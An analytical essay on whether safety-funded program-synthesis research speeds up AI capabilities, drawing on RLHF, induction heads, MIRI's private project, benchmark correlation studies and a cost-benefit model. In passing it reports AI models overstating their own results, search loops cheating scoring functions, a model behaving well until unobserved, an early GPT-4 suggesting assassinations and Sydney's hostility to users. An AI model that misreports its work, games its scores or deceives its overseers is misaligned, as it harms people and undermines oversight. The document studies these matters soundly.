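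Choosing the right experiment is a different skill from writing the code for it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude interpreted the results. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts' attempts at each problem. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

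Models are still weaker at invention. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method, so they were not really inventing it.

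These general models now do ordinary program synthesis too. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without the source code. Clark reports that every model scored zero when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had rebuilt 18.5% of the 200 programs well enough to pass every test, and 70.5% well enough to pass more than 95% of the tests.

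A grant for another variation on evolutionary search would add very little. The field is crowded, and ideas spread fast even without the original code. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and by October an open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), had matched or beaten its reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Companies that want self-improving agents are also paying frontier developers for the most important part, the model.

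Library learning might do more, but the evidence from these agents is modest. Yang and colleagues checked how often their evolved agents used self-written tools on 269 ordinary tasks. The agents used their text-search tools 8.6% of the time with the GPT models and 23.6% with the DeepSeek models. They used tools for viewing selected lines on more than a third of tasks. One elaborate tool for reading old records was never useful outside self-modification.

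Specifications could matter more than search. A loop like AlphaEvolve's can work only where someone has written a scoring function, and a bad function can reward tricks like the one behind the 1,000% accuracy. Research that turns vague aims into precise, checkable statements would let such loops take on more tasks and waste less effort on cheating. In the formula above, a faster search gives a one-time gain, but a reliable score for AI research itself could raise g. Few safety-funded specifications come close to providing such a score; one written for a payment system, for example, can't be used to judge whether a new training method is good.

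The largest contribution would be an idea that neither the models nor the companies would soon have produced. Epoch AI's result suggests that such ideas are still scarce, and METR's suggests that AI agents can do much of the engineering needed to test one once it is published. Having agents do this work makes routine spillover less important and original spillover more important. It also weakens Paul Christiano's 2023 argument that a clever idea from a small safety team matters little compared with spending on larger networks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, because researchers need it to test which ideas work.

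### A new method on a small machine

Some program-search systems need very little hardware. AlexNot uses about 30 seconds of processor time on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which costs $0.000035, so a dollar pays for more than 28,000 attempts. Case and Danger estimate that this is over 5,000 times cheaper than entries with similar scores in the 2025 contest. On the contest's hardware, AlexNot attempted 240 puzzles in under five minutes. Case and Danger see cheap, readable AI as a way to prevent a few companies from holding all the power.

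Self-improvement has become cheap as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model use. SelfSearch's ten generations with DeepSeek's models cost $4.03, and the resulting agent tied for first place with OpenAI's Codex in a comparison of scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. *Mendel Gödel Machine*'s run took 40 hours on eight high-end chips, which a university could afford. But these loops all use a model that someone else trained at great expense, whereas AlexNot does not use one.

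Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a method that needs no giant model could be dangerous. The human brain shows that a learning algorithm can master science, business and engineering on about as much power as a light bulb uses. Byrnes expects that people will eventually find such an algorithm and that it will differ from today's language models. Until it is complete, he predicts, it will do worse than them on every test and seem irrelevant. Once it works, he thinks reaching an AI far beyond people might take no more than 30 person-years of research. He guesses that a human-level system could run, and even be trained, on one gaming graphics card.

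If Byrnes is right, AlexNot's low score is no reassurance, since a future winner would look unimpressive too. The argument also applies with special force to the library bet, whose supporters are deliberately looking for an efficient alternative to neural networks. (Byrnes himself has in mind an algorithm like the brain's, not a search through programs.)

There are good reasons to think any particular grant is unlikely to have this effect. The brain is proof that efficient general intelligence is possible, but not that program search will lead to it or that the last steps will be quick. DreamCoder and its successors have been cheap to run and readable for years without any sudden takeoff. Language models have also become much stronger since Byrnes wrote, so a new approach would have to improve more before it surprised anyone. But those models could also help a small team make progress faster.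 One researcher at Mirendil, a start-up, trained a decent coding model from scratch in three and a half months with AI assistance and less than $10 million of computing power. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe two problems that would make such a surprise hard to handle. The first is adaptation lag, where capabilities change faster than developers can test safeguards or governments can respond. The second is proliferation, since a stolen system that can improve itself may be fairly harmless at first and very dangerous months later. Even their threshold for rapid improvement "with little compute" allows up to 100 times what leading developers use for training. A system that improved itself on office computers would use far less than that, and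 almost nobody would be in a position to notice.

### Rules that count training operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer knows how much compute a model used before anyone has tested it.

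More efficient methods weaken a legal threshold based on computing operations. If a dangerous ability takes K operations with today's methods, a method that is E times as efficient needs only K/E. A model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and so come under the Californian law, would fall below its threshold with any method more than three times as efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the model would fall below the threshold in about seven months, without any help from program synthesis.

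A rule about training computation would also miss program-based AI such as AlexNot, which has no neural network to train, however capable it became. Such a rule would only partly cover self-modifying agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50% without further training, because only its scaffold changed.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains give more people access to a given capability, but also let the richest developers do more with what they have. If a new method makes computing power ten times as effective, a small developer with 1 unit can do what used to take 10, while a large developer with 1,000 units can do what used to take 10,000. This is partly reassuring, because the large developer will probably meet each new danger first, giving governments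 that watch it closely time to prepare before the capability spreads.

This works only if the large developer adopts the method in time and the method keeps improving with more hardware. The first condition could fail in Byrnes's scenario, because a small team might finish before anyone else takes its approach seriously. Even if both conditions hold, if 10 units are enough to design a weapon, a small developer with 10 units can design one however far ahead the large developer is. The lead helps only if people use the time to build defences.

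Kaplan's figures suggest that training-compute thresholds are failing anyway. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. A funder therefore shouldn't treat the 10²⁶ threshold as a working safeguard that a synthesis grant might destroy.

Governments can still tell who is building powerful AI from the hardware it requires. A high-end chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 800 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a developer needs thousands of chips to finish in weeks or months. Governments can find data centres of that size even when the training run falls below a legal threshold, but they could not find a self-improving program on a gaming computer.

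## What happened when earlier safety research fed into capabilities?

Most of the spillover feared from program synthesis has not happened yet, so the best guide to its likely size is older safety research, which has had time to affect capabilities. Training on human ratings helped produce ChatGPT. A study of how language models copy text influenced the design of a new kind of network. One organisation spent years looking for a transparent replacement for today's training methods, mostly in private because it feared spillover.

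### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. The usual rule is

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model expects people to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores.

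Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest workable plans for safe AI would have people judge an AI's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it on their judgements. He expected the basic version to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But most researchers he spoke to at the time thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few cared about its deeper problems. He hoped that a working version would get people to start fixing them.

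Christiano's colleagues finished a version of RLHF for language models in 2019, and a later team put the method into products. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF. According to a UBS estimate quoted in the comments on Christiano's post, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

Christiano published his defence of the work that same month. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano answered that ChatGPT became popular because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

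Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion amounted to an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano readily accepted. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

| Estimate by | What it covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
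| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano thought his own work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. At 0.3% of four years, that is a little over four days, an estimate he called a wild guess. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which on his figures means four weeks or more. His estimate was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does. He also worried about a race between Microsoft and Google, which an estimate in weeks doesn't really capture.

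Nobody could rerun 2022 without RLHF, so both sides compared existing models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest, though OpenAI may have changed the training data as well. Then Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was aggressive towards users. One forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a chatbot was fit to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

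Another commenter argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a good answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If the work brought RLHF forward by two years, it brought forward its use for both safety and capabilities, so "someone would have done it anyway" cannot excuse the harm without also discounting the benefit.

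The objection Christiano found most convincing is that developing RLHF early brought less benefit than he had expected. He had thought more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, would start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

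Christiano was right that safety researchers are few. In *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, Hobbhahn and Räuker roughly estimate that one in 100 AI papers in 2021 was about safety. They add that safety researchers may have disproportionate influence because they are unusually interested in the most advanced systems. With RLHF, for example, a small group worked on the part of the technology that was about to become important.

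RLHF soon became a standard stage in training chatbots, and developers used it both to make models more useful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible, and then to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but the example shows that a safety method can increase the risk of misuse if a developer applies only half of it.

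### Induction heads

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Its supporters hope that people will one day be able to examine a model's internal workings to check whether it is deceiving them. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious kind, tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one such algorithm. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that lets the model look back at earlier text. Some of its components, called induction heads, find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the model has just written "Mrs", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

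The computation needed for attention grows with n², where n is the length of the text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted a mechanism whose computation grows with n log n. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, attention needs 100 times as much computation, while their mechanism needs about 13 times as much. Existing mechanisms that needed less computation than attention were worse at modelling language, and Fu and colleagues used two small tests to find out why.

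One test was modelled on induction heads. A model reads a string of letters containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again at the end, it must recall the letter that followed it the first time. Guessing gives 5% accuracy. Two existing mechanisms scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while attention scored 100%. In the other test, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must give the number paired with a particular letter. The same two mechanisms scored 86% and 78%, and attention again scored 100%. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, that scored 100% on the first test and 99.8% on the second. It also did better than the two existing mechanisms on real language.

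Anthropic's paper on induction heads gave the designers of H3 a way to diagnose what their models lacked. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) reports that two capability papers cited the induction heads work as a core motivation, and that their authors confirmed this. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* names the papers on H3 and a successor, Hyena, as having drawn on that work.

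It is harder to say how much difference this made. Associative recall was an older, very similar test, so Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's help. In the comments on the forum post, Chan wrote that he knew of no real capability advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. But he warned against taking much comfort from this, because so few new designs last that each case is weak evidence, and because one that did last could have a very large effect.

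*Zoology* (2023) continued H3's work on recall in efficient language models. The better-known Mamba design, which Tri Dao developed with Albert Gu, also builds on H3, and companies including NVIDIA have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Chan's comment is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2023, though H3 deserves only part of the credit for Mamba, and Anthropic only part of the credit for H3.

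The size of the spillover also depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts informal studies of odd behaviour in attention and says they led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Most of that work had nothing to do with safety funding, but it suggests that understanding a network often helps people improve it.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that better interpretability tools would probably help safety and capabilities in proportion, and that interpretability research might have contributed so little to capabilities only because its tools were still poor. They recommended sharing risky findings with a few trusted people first. They considered basic insights into how networks work riskier than methods for detecting one particular thing, and further evidence for a known result the least risky. They also warned that a few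 findings would have most of the impact, so five harmless publications would be little evidence that the sixth was safe.

Some of the researchers consulted thought that choosing the right project mattered more than deciding whether to publish. Neel Nanda said that if publishing a result would do net harm, it would probably have been better to work on something else. Stephen Casper gave similar advice, but pointed out that many ways of making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse. Work on program libraries doesn't have this tradeoff to limit capability spillover, since compression helps both readability and search.

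### MIRI's private search for new foundations

The closest precedent for the library bet is a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on AI safety. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. MIRI wanted the alternative to be transparent from the start and as widely applicable as gradient descent, but did not expect it to compete with neural networks on speed or convenience.

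MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. Soares explained with two comparisons why he could not predict the spillover. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. This tracks errors but does not speed up calculations, and MIRI could safely publish a safety idea of that kind. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A successful theory of transparent AI might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

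MIRI also adopted the policy because its researchers had found themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at private retreats. Soares expected the policy to speed up the research overall, even though recruiting, fundraising and getting outside criticism would become harder.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The project was also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work. By 2024, MIRI was no longer relying on technical research. Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission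 and Strategy Update* (2024) that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

No spillover from the project is publicly known, but this is poor evidence that secrecy works. A project that doesn't produce a useful method has little to leak, and outsiders cannot see what unpublished research might have led to. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure by keeping away people who could have spotted a mistake, though MIRI does not say so.

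The failure is better evidence about the chance of success. A group at MIRI, which was spending about $7 million a year in total, cared a great deal about the problem but gave up on a readable alternative to neural networks after about three years. Supporters of the library bet can fairly reply that MIRI had no AI agents to write its code, and that a single failure doesn't prove much. But the agents that now make such a project cheaper are themselves neural networks, and the replacement has to catch up with them.

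### Does a safety benchmark measure safety?

In each of these cases, people argued about spillover without measuring it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to use measurements in a related dispute. (This is a different Ren from the DeepSeek researcher.) They wanted to know which safety benchmarks make it easy to present capability gains as safety gains, which they call "safetywashing".

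They began with a table of scores for language models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is its rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is the weight that the analysis gives to that benchmark. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models.

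They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

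| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attempts to talk it into causing harm | −31.4% |
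| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. General benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is 80% is hard to distinguish from another test of general ability. Where the correlation was negative, stronger models did worse, flattering users more and containing more information that could help someone build a weapon.

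How a benchmark is scored can decide how closely it tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues conclude that arguments about which research is "really" safety are a poor guide, and name grant applications among the places where researchers have reason to present capability work as safety work.

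Later studies have supported the concern but complicated the method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models very differently. BBQ-accuracy, a popular test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Benchmarks for supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were hard to tell apart, which gives some support to combining them into a single score.

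How closely a safety measure appears to track general capability can depend heavily on the number of models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI models correctly recognised harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work. Across the first nine models, this rate had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. With only the first nine results, researchers would have dismissed a useful safety measure as a test of knowledge.

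Even a benchmark with a low correlation may miss the danger that matters most, and testing more models would not fix this, because a model can do better on most safety benchmarks and still be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might be considered less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot.

### Trying the test on program synthesis

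A funder could apply the method to verified code fairly cheaply. It would calculate capabilities scores for 30 or more language models, then test how well each one proves that a program meets a given specification and how well it spots specifications that a wrong program could satisfy. If proving had a correlation of 85% with capability and spotting bad specifications only 30%, the funder would have some reason to treat the second skill as a separate problem that stronger models will not solve by themselves. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have run the comparison.

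The scoring would need care. Wang and colleagues found that a program that called every record "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on one benchmark's main measure, the F1 score. If a share π of the items are bad, calling all of them bad earns

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

If 60% of the specifications in the funder's test were faulty, a model could score 0.75 by rejecting every specification, good or faulty. The funder should therefore also report how many good specifications each model accepts.

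The method does not suit the library bet. AlexNot solves puzzles with coloured grids and cannot take a test of medical knowledge, so it has no capabilities score. The funder could run a different experiment to measure how much AlexNot improves a neural partner.

Even for verified code, a high correlation would mean that models with more general ability tend to write better proofs, which could be true without the grant. It would not show that the grant had sped up AI. The correlation could also miss a real effect. If a funded tool added ten points to every model's score on the proof test, the models would keep the same order and the rank correlation would not change. If the funded work instead contributed an idea to capabilities research, as the work on induction heads did, the gain might appear years later in a system that nobody had thought to test.

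A high correlation is more useful as evidence about a grant's benefit. If proof-writing improves whenever models improve, companies will probably produce much of that improvement without the funder's money. Ren and colleagues reach the same conclusion about safety research in general, and advise researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow.

A funder has to compare the same model with and without the funded work to measure its effect. This comparison doesn't show whether somebody else would have done the same work a few months later, which was the hardest question in the argument over RLHF.

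### How far the cases carry over

RLHF had a large effect quickly because OpenAI was already selling access to its language models and could release a better-behaved version as soon as it was ready. Program-based general AI has no comparable product. Even if a grant for library learning met all its goals, a general assistant that anyone could sell could still be years away, so the grant is unlikely to set off a rush like the one that followed ChatGPT.

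The proof bet is much more like RLHF, because coding models are already on the market and a company could use a better way of training them to write correct code in its next release. The tools bet is more like the work on induction heads, because benchmarks and checkers help other people find out what their models lack. Tests are also easier to copy than almost anything else a grant can fund, and H3's designers adopted one from safety research.

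MIRI's project is the best match for the library bet. Soares made a point about it in 2018 that matters more today. If neural networks are already close to general AI, new foundations will probably arrive too late to speed it up, so spillover is less of a concern. But they would then also arrive too late to replace the networks. A funder who treats the short time left as a reason to worry less about spillover should also treat it as a reason to expect less safety benefit. The main way to finish in time would be to have AI agents do most of the engineering, but that would help anyone who copied the safety team's idea just as much as the team itself.

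## How can the safety gain be weighed against the acceleration?

If a program-synthesis project could both reduce the risk from AI and speed up AI development, a funder weighing the two needs to estimate the grant's counterfactual effect, meaning what would happen with the grant compared with what would happen without it. That depends largely on how much of the same work companies would pay for anyway.

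### What private investors already pay for

Companies that produce machine-checked proofs have attracted the most money. Axiom Math trains its models to write proofs in Lean and feeds the checked proofs back into training. It raised $64 million in October 2025 and another $200 million the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe to use* (2026). Its competitor Harmonic raised $120 million in one round, and Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reports that much of it will be spent on computing power. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) gives valuations of $1.6 billion for Axiom and $1.45 billion for Harmonic.

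Harmonic began with mathematics, but in October 2026 it extended its prover to C programs and chip designs, as EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* describes. Private investors therefore now fund much of the work on formal proof, including proofs about ordinary software.

The verification company &Truth raised $70 million the same month. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the company described its investors as leaders in AI safety and venture capital but did not name them. The effect of safety money in a mixed round like this is hard to determine. If venture investors would otherwise have supplied the same money, the safety investors changed little except who owns the company. &Truth also plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software, the kind of public good that funders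 often assume no company will provide.

Program search has attracted less investment. The founders of Hiverge led Google DeepMind's early work on using AI to discover algorithms, and their company now sells a system that evolves and tests competing algorithms for a customer's problem. Dina (2026), in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*, puts its total funding at about $45 million. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reports that two Stanford professors' startup raised $110 million.

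| Company | What it works on | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom Math | Machine-checked proofs for mathematics and code | $264 million in two rounds |
| Harmonic | Machine-checked proofs for mathematics, code and chips | $120 million in one round |
| Noeri | Self-improving AI | $110 million |
| &Truth | Proofs that code meets formal requirements | $70 million |
| Hiverge | Automated search for algorithms | About $45 million |
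| Sequent | Proofs that code obeys safety rules | $2.2 million |

These sums total about $611 million. The table leaves out the frontier laboratories, which may well spend more than all six companies together.

It also leaves out Ndea, the closest private match to the library bet, because its funding is uncertain. NeuronFeed, a website that profiles AI companies, says that Ndea raised roughly $43 million at its founding in January 2025. But SiliconANGLE's *François Chollet reveals he's leading a new startup* (2025), a news report from that month, said it was unclear whether the company had raised anything, and Y Combinator's profile gives no figure. The profile lists a team of 15, so Ndea has some money, but the $43 million figure is too uncertain for a funder to base a calculation on.

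A small investor can plausibly make a large difference to a small company, for good or ill, however much money the rest of the field has. A $2 million grant is about a third of one percent of the total in the table, but it is over 4% of Hiverge's funding and nearly as much as Sequent's whole first round. Jaan Tallinn's investment firm co-led that round (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*). Sequent's technical head is Ramana Kumar, the former DeepMind safety researcher who found the fault in Lean's kernel, and its first paying customer is an exchange that lost money in 2023 through a compiler bug.

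### A small share of spending can have a large effect

Comparing budgets is evidence that a grant has a small effect only if it pays for more of the work that others already fund. A grant for a neglected idea could have a much larger effect.

Private companies have reasons to neglect some of what the library bet needs. Hiverge's chief executive, Alhussein Fawzi, told Dina that the greatest economic value comes from algorithms designed for individual companies' problems, with less coming from better general-purpose ones. A company with that view has little reason to spend years on a general method for learning readable libraries. Hiverge's own search system is fairly general, though, and could benefit from a better method.

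It is harder to tell whether the frontier laboratories neglect the idea. When Chollet launched Ndea, he said that all of them were exploring program synthesis. But The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans* describes most laboratories as treating it as a small component, whereas Ndea gives it equal weight with deep learning. Both accounts could be true if many developers use program search as a component but very few try to build general AI around it. The library bet would then be neglected even though the field around it is crowded.

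Ndea's founders think program synthesis is roughly where deep learning was in 2012. If they are right, current spending on program synthesis is a poor guide to its future importance, since deep learning was also a small, modestly funded field then. They could easily be wrong, and Chollet himself gives Ndea only a "small but real chance" of a breakthrough.

The counterfactual acceleration from an idea depends on how much it speeds up progress and how long everyone else would have taken to find it. In rough terms,

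t ≈ s × m

where t is the acceleration in months, s is the proportion by which the idea speeds up AI progress, and m is the number of months by which the grant brings the idea forward. Suppose an idea makes progress 5% faster, and somebody else would have found it ten months later. The grant then brings powerful AI closer by about half a month. If a company would have found the idea after five months, the acceleration is about a quarter of a month. If the company would have found it the next month, the acceleration is about a day and a half.

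Nobody observes m. Hobbhahn and Räuker list the claim that "someone else would have found it" among the likely rationalisations of people who want to do accelerating work, because it is easy to say and very hard to check. Grant applicants also have an incentive to argue both that their idea is original, which makes the proposal look more valuable, and that others are about to have it, which makes the proposal look less dangerous. A funder should not let the same applicant make both arguments about the same idea.

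### A simple model with invented numbers

To compare safety with acceleration, a funder can express both as changes in the probability of a catastrophe. A simple model is

benefit = q × w × r

cost = t × h

where

- q is the increase in the chance of a usable safety result
- w is the chance that developers adopt the result
- r is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe if they do
- t is the number of months of acceleration the grant causes
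- h is the increase in the probability of catastrophe from each month of acceleration.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. In this example, a grant for the library bet raises the chance of success by one percentage point (q = 0.01), success would cut the risk of catastrophe by five points if developers adopted the result (r = 0.05), and each month lost adds a tenth of a point to that risk (h = 0.001).

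The method has a 90% chance of staying niche, in which case few developers adopt it (w = 0.05) and it causes no acceleration. It has a 10% chance of becoming competitive with neural AI, in which case adoption is much more likely (w = 0.5) but the grant also brings powerful AI half a month closer (t = 0.5).

| Chances in a million | Method stays niche | Method competes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
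| Benefit if this happens | 25 | 250 | |
| Cost if this happens | 0 | 500 | |
| Benefit × probability of the case | 22.5 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Cost × probability of the case | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The expected safety benefit is 0.0000475 and the expected harm from acceleration is 0.00005, so the grant narrowly fails. All of the harm and a little over half of the benefit come from the competitive case, because the research's safety value and its capability spillover rise together.

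With these numbers, the grant is worth making only if the chance that the method competes is below about 9%. At 20%, the expected benefit rises to 70 in a million, but the expected harm rises to 100. At 5%, the benefit is about 36 and the harm is 25. An applicant who persuades the funder that the method will probably work therefore weakens the case for the grant, unless success would also bring more safety or less acceleration than assumed here.

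If half the acceleration would have come anyway, because a company such as Ndea would have found the same idea in half the time, the expected harm falls to 25 in a million and the grant passes comfortably. If the method becomes competitive, the benefit and the harm are now both 250 in a million, so they cancel out. The whole expected net gain of 22.5 in a million therefore comes from the case where the method stays niche. On these numbers, a funder who supports the library bet in the hope of replacing neural AI would get all the expected net gain from the outcome where that hope fails.

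The funder also has to discount the benefit for what would have happened anyway, as in the argument over RLHF. If companies would have produced half the safety result without the grant, the expected benefit falls to about 24 in a million, just under the expected harm of 25 in a million, and the grant again fails the test. To justify the grant, the funder needs a reason to think that companies would supply the acceleration but not the safety result. Sometimes there is a good one, because a company that wants powerful AI has a strong reason to develop a better search and much less reason to check that people can understand the library the search produces.

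*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) states that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default. By this standard, the safety gain from a program-synthesis grant includes only the readability or assurance that ordinary progress would not have produced. The paper also recommends that researchers report safety and capability results together.

### Developers may spend the safety gain on speed

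The model assumes that developers keep any safety they gain. They might instead use it to build more powerful systems, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Suppose the risk of a disaster is proportional to an AI system's performance, and a safety breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance. If developers change nothing else, the risk falls by half. If they respond by raising performance 50%, it falls by only a quarter. If they double performance, the risk returns to its original level.

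Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, offer a tool for exploring this problem. GovAI, the AI policy research centre that published it, introduces the tool by imagining a breakthrough that lets developers align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and asking whether AI becomes safer once everyone learns to use it. The forum post *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without thought about how people deploy and govern it. Competition makes the problem worse, but even a developer with no rivals might trade some safety for performance.

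Offsetting is easy to add to the benefit-cost model. If developers spend a share o of the safety gain on performance, then

benefit = (1 − o) × q × w × r

The library grant passed when half its acceleration would have come anyway, with a benefit of 47.5 in a million and a harm of 25. If developers give up half the safety gain for more performance, the benefit falls to about 24 and the grant fails. This calculation still favors the grant, because it leaves out the chance that the extra performance could bring dangerous systems closer and so raise the harm. If developers take on more risk than the breakthrough removed (o above 1), the safety result increases risk overall.

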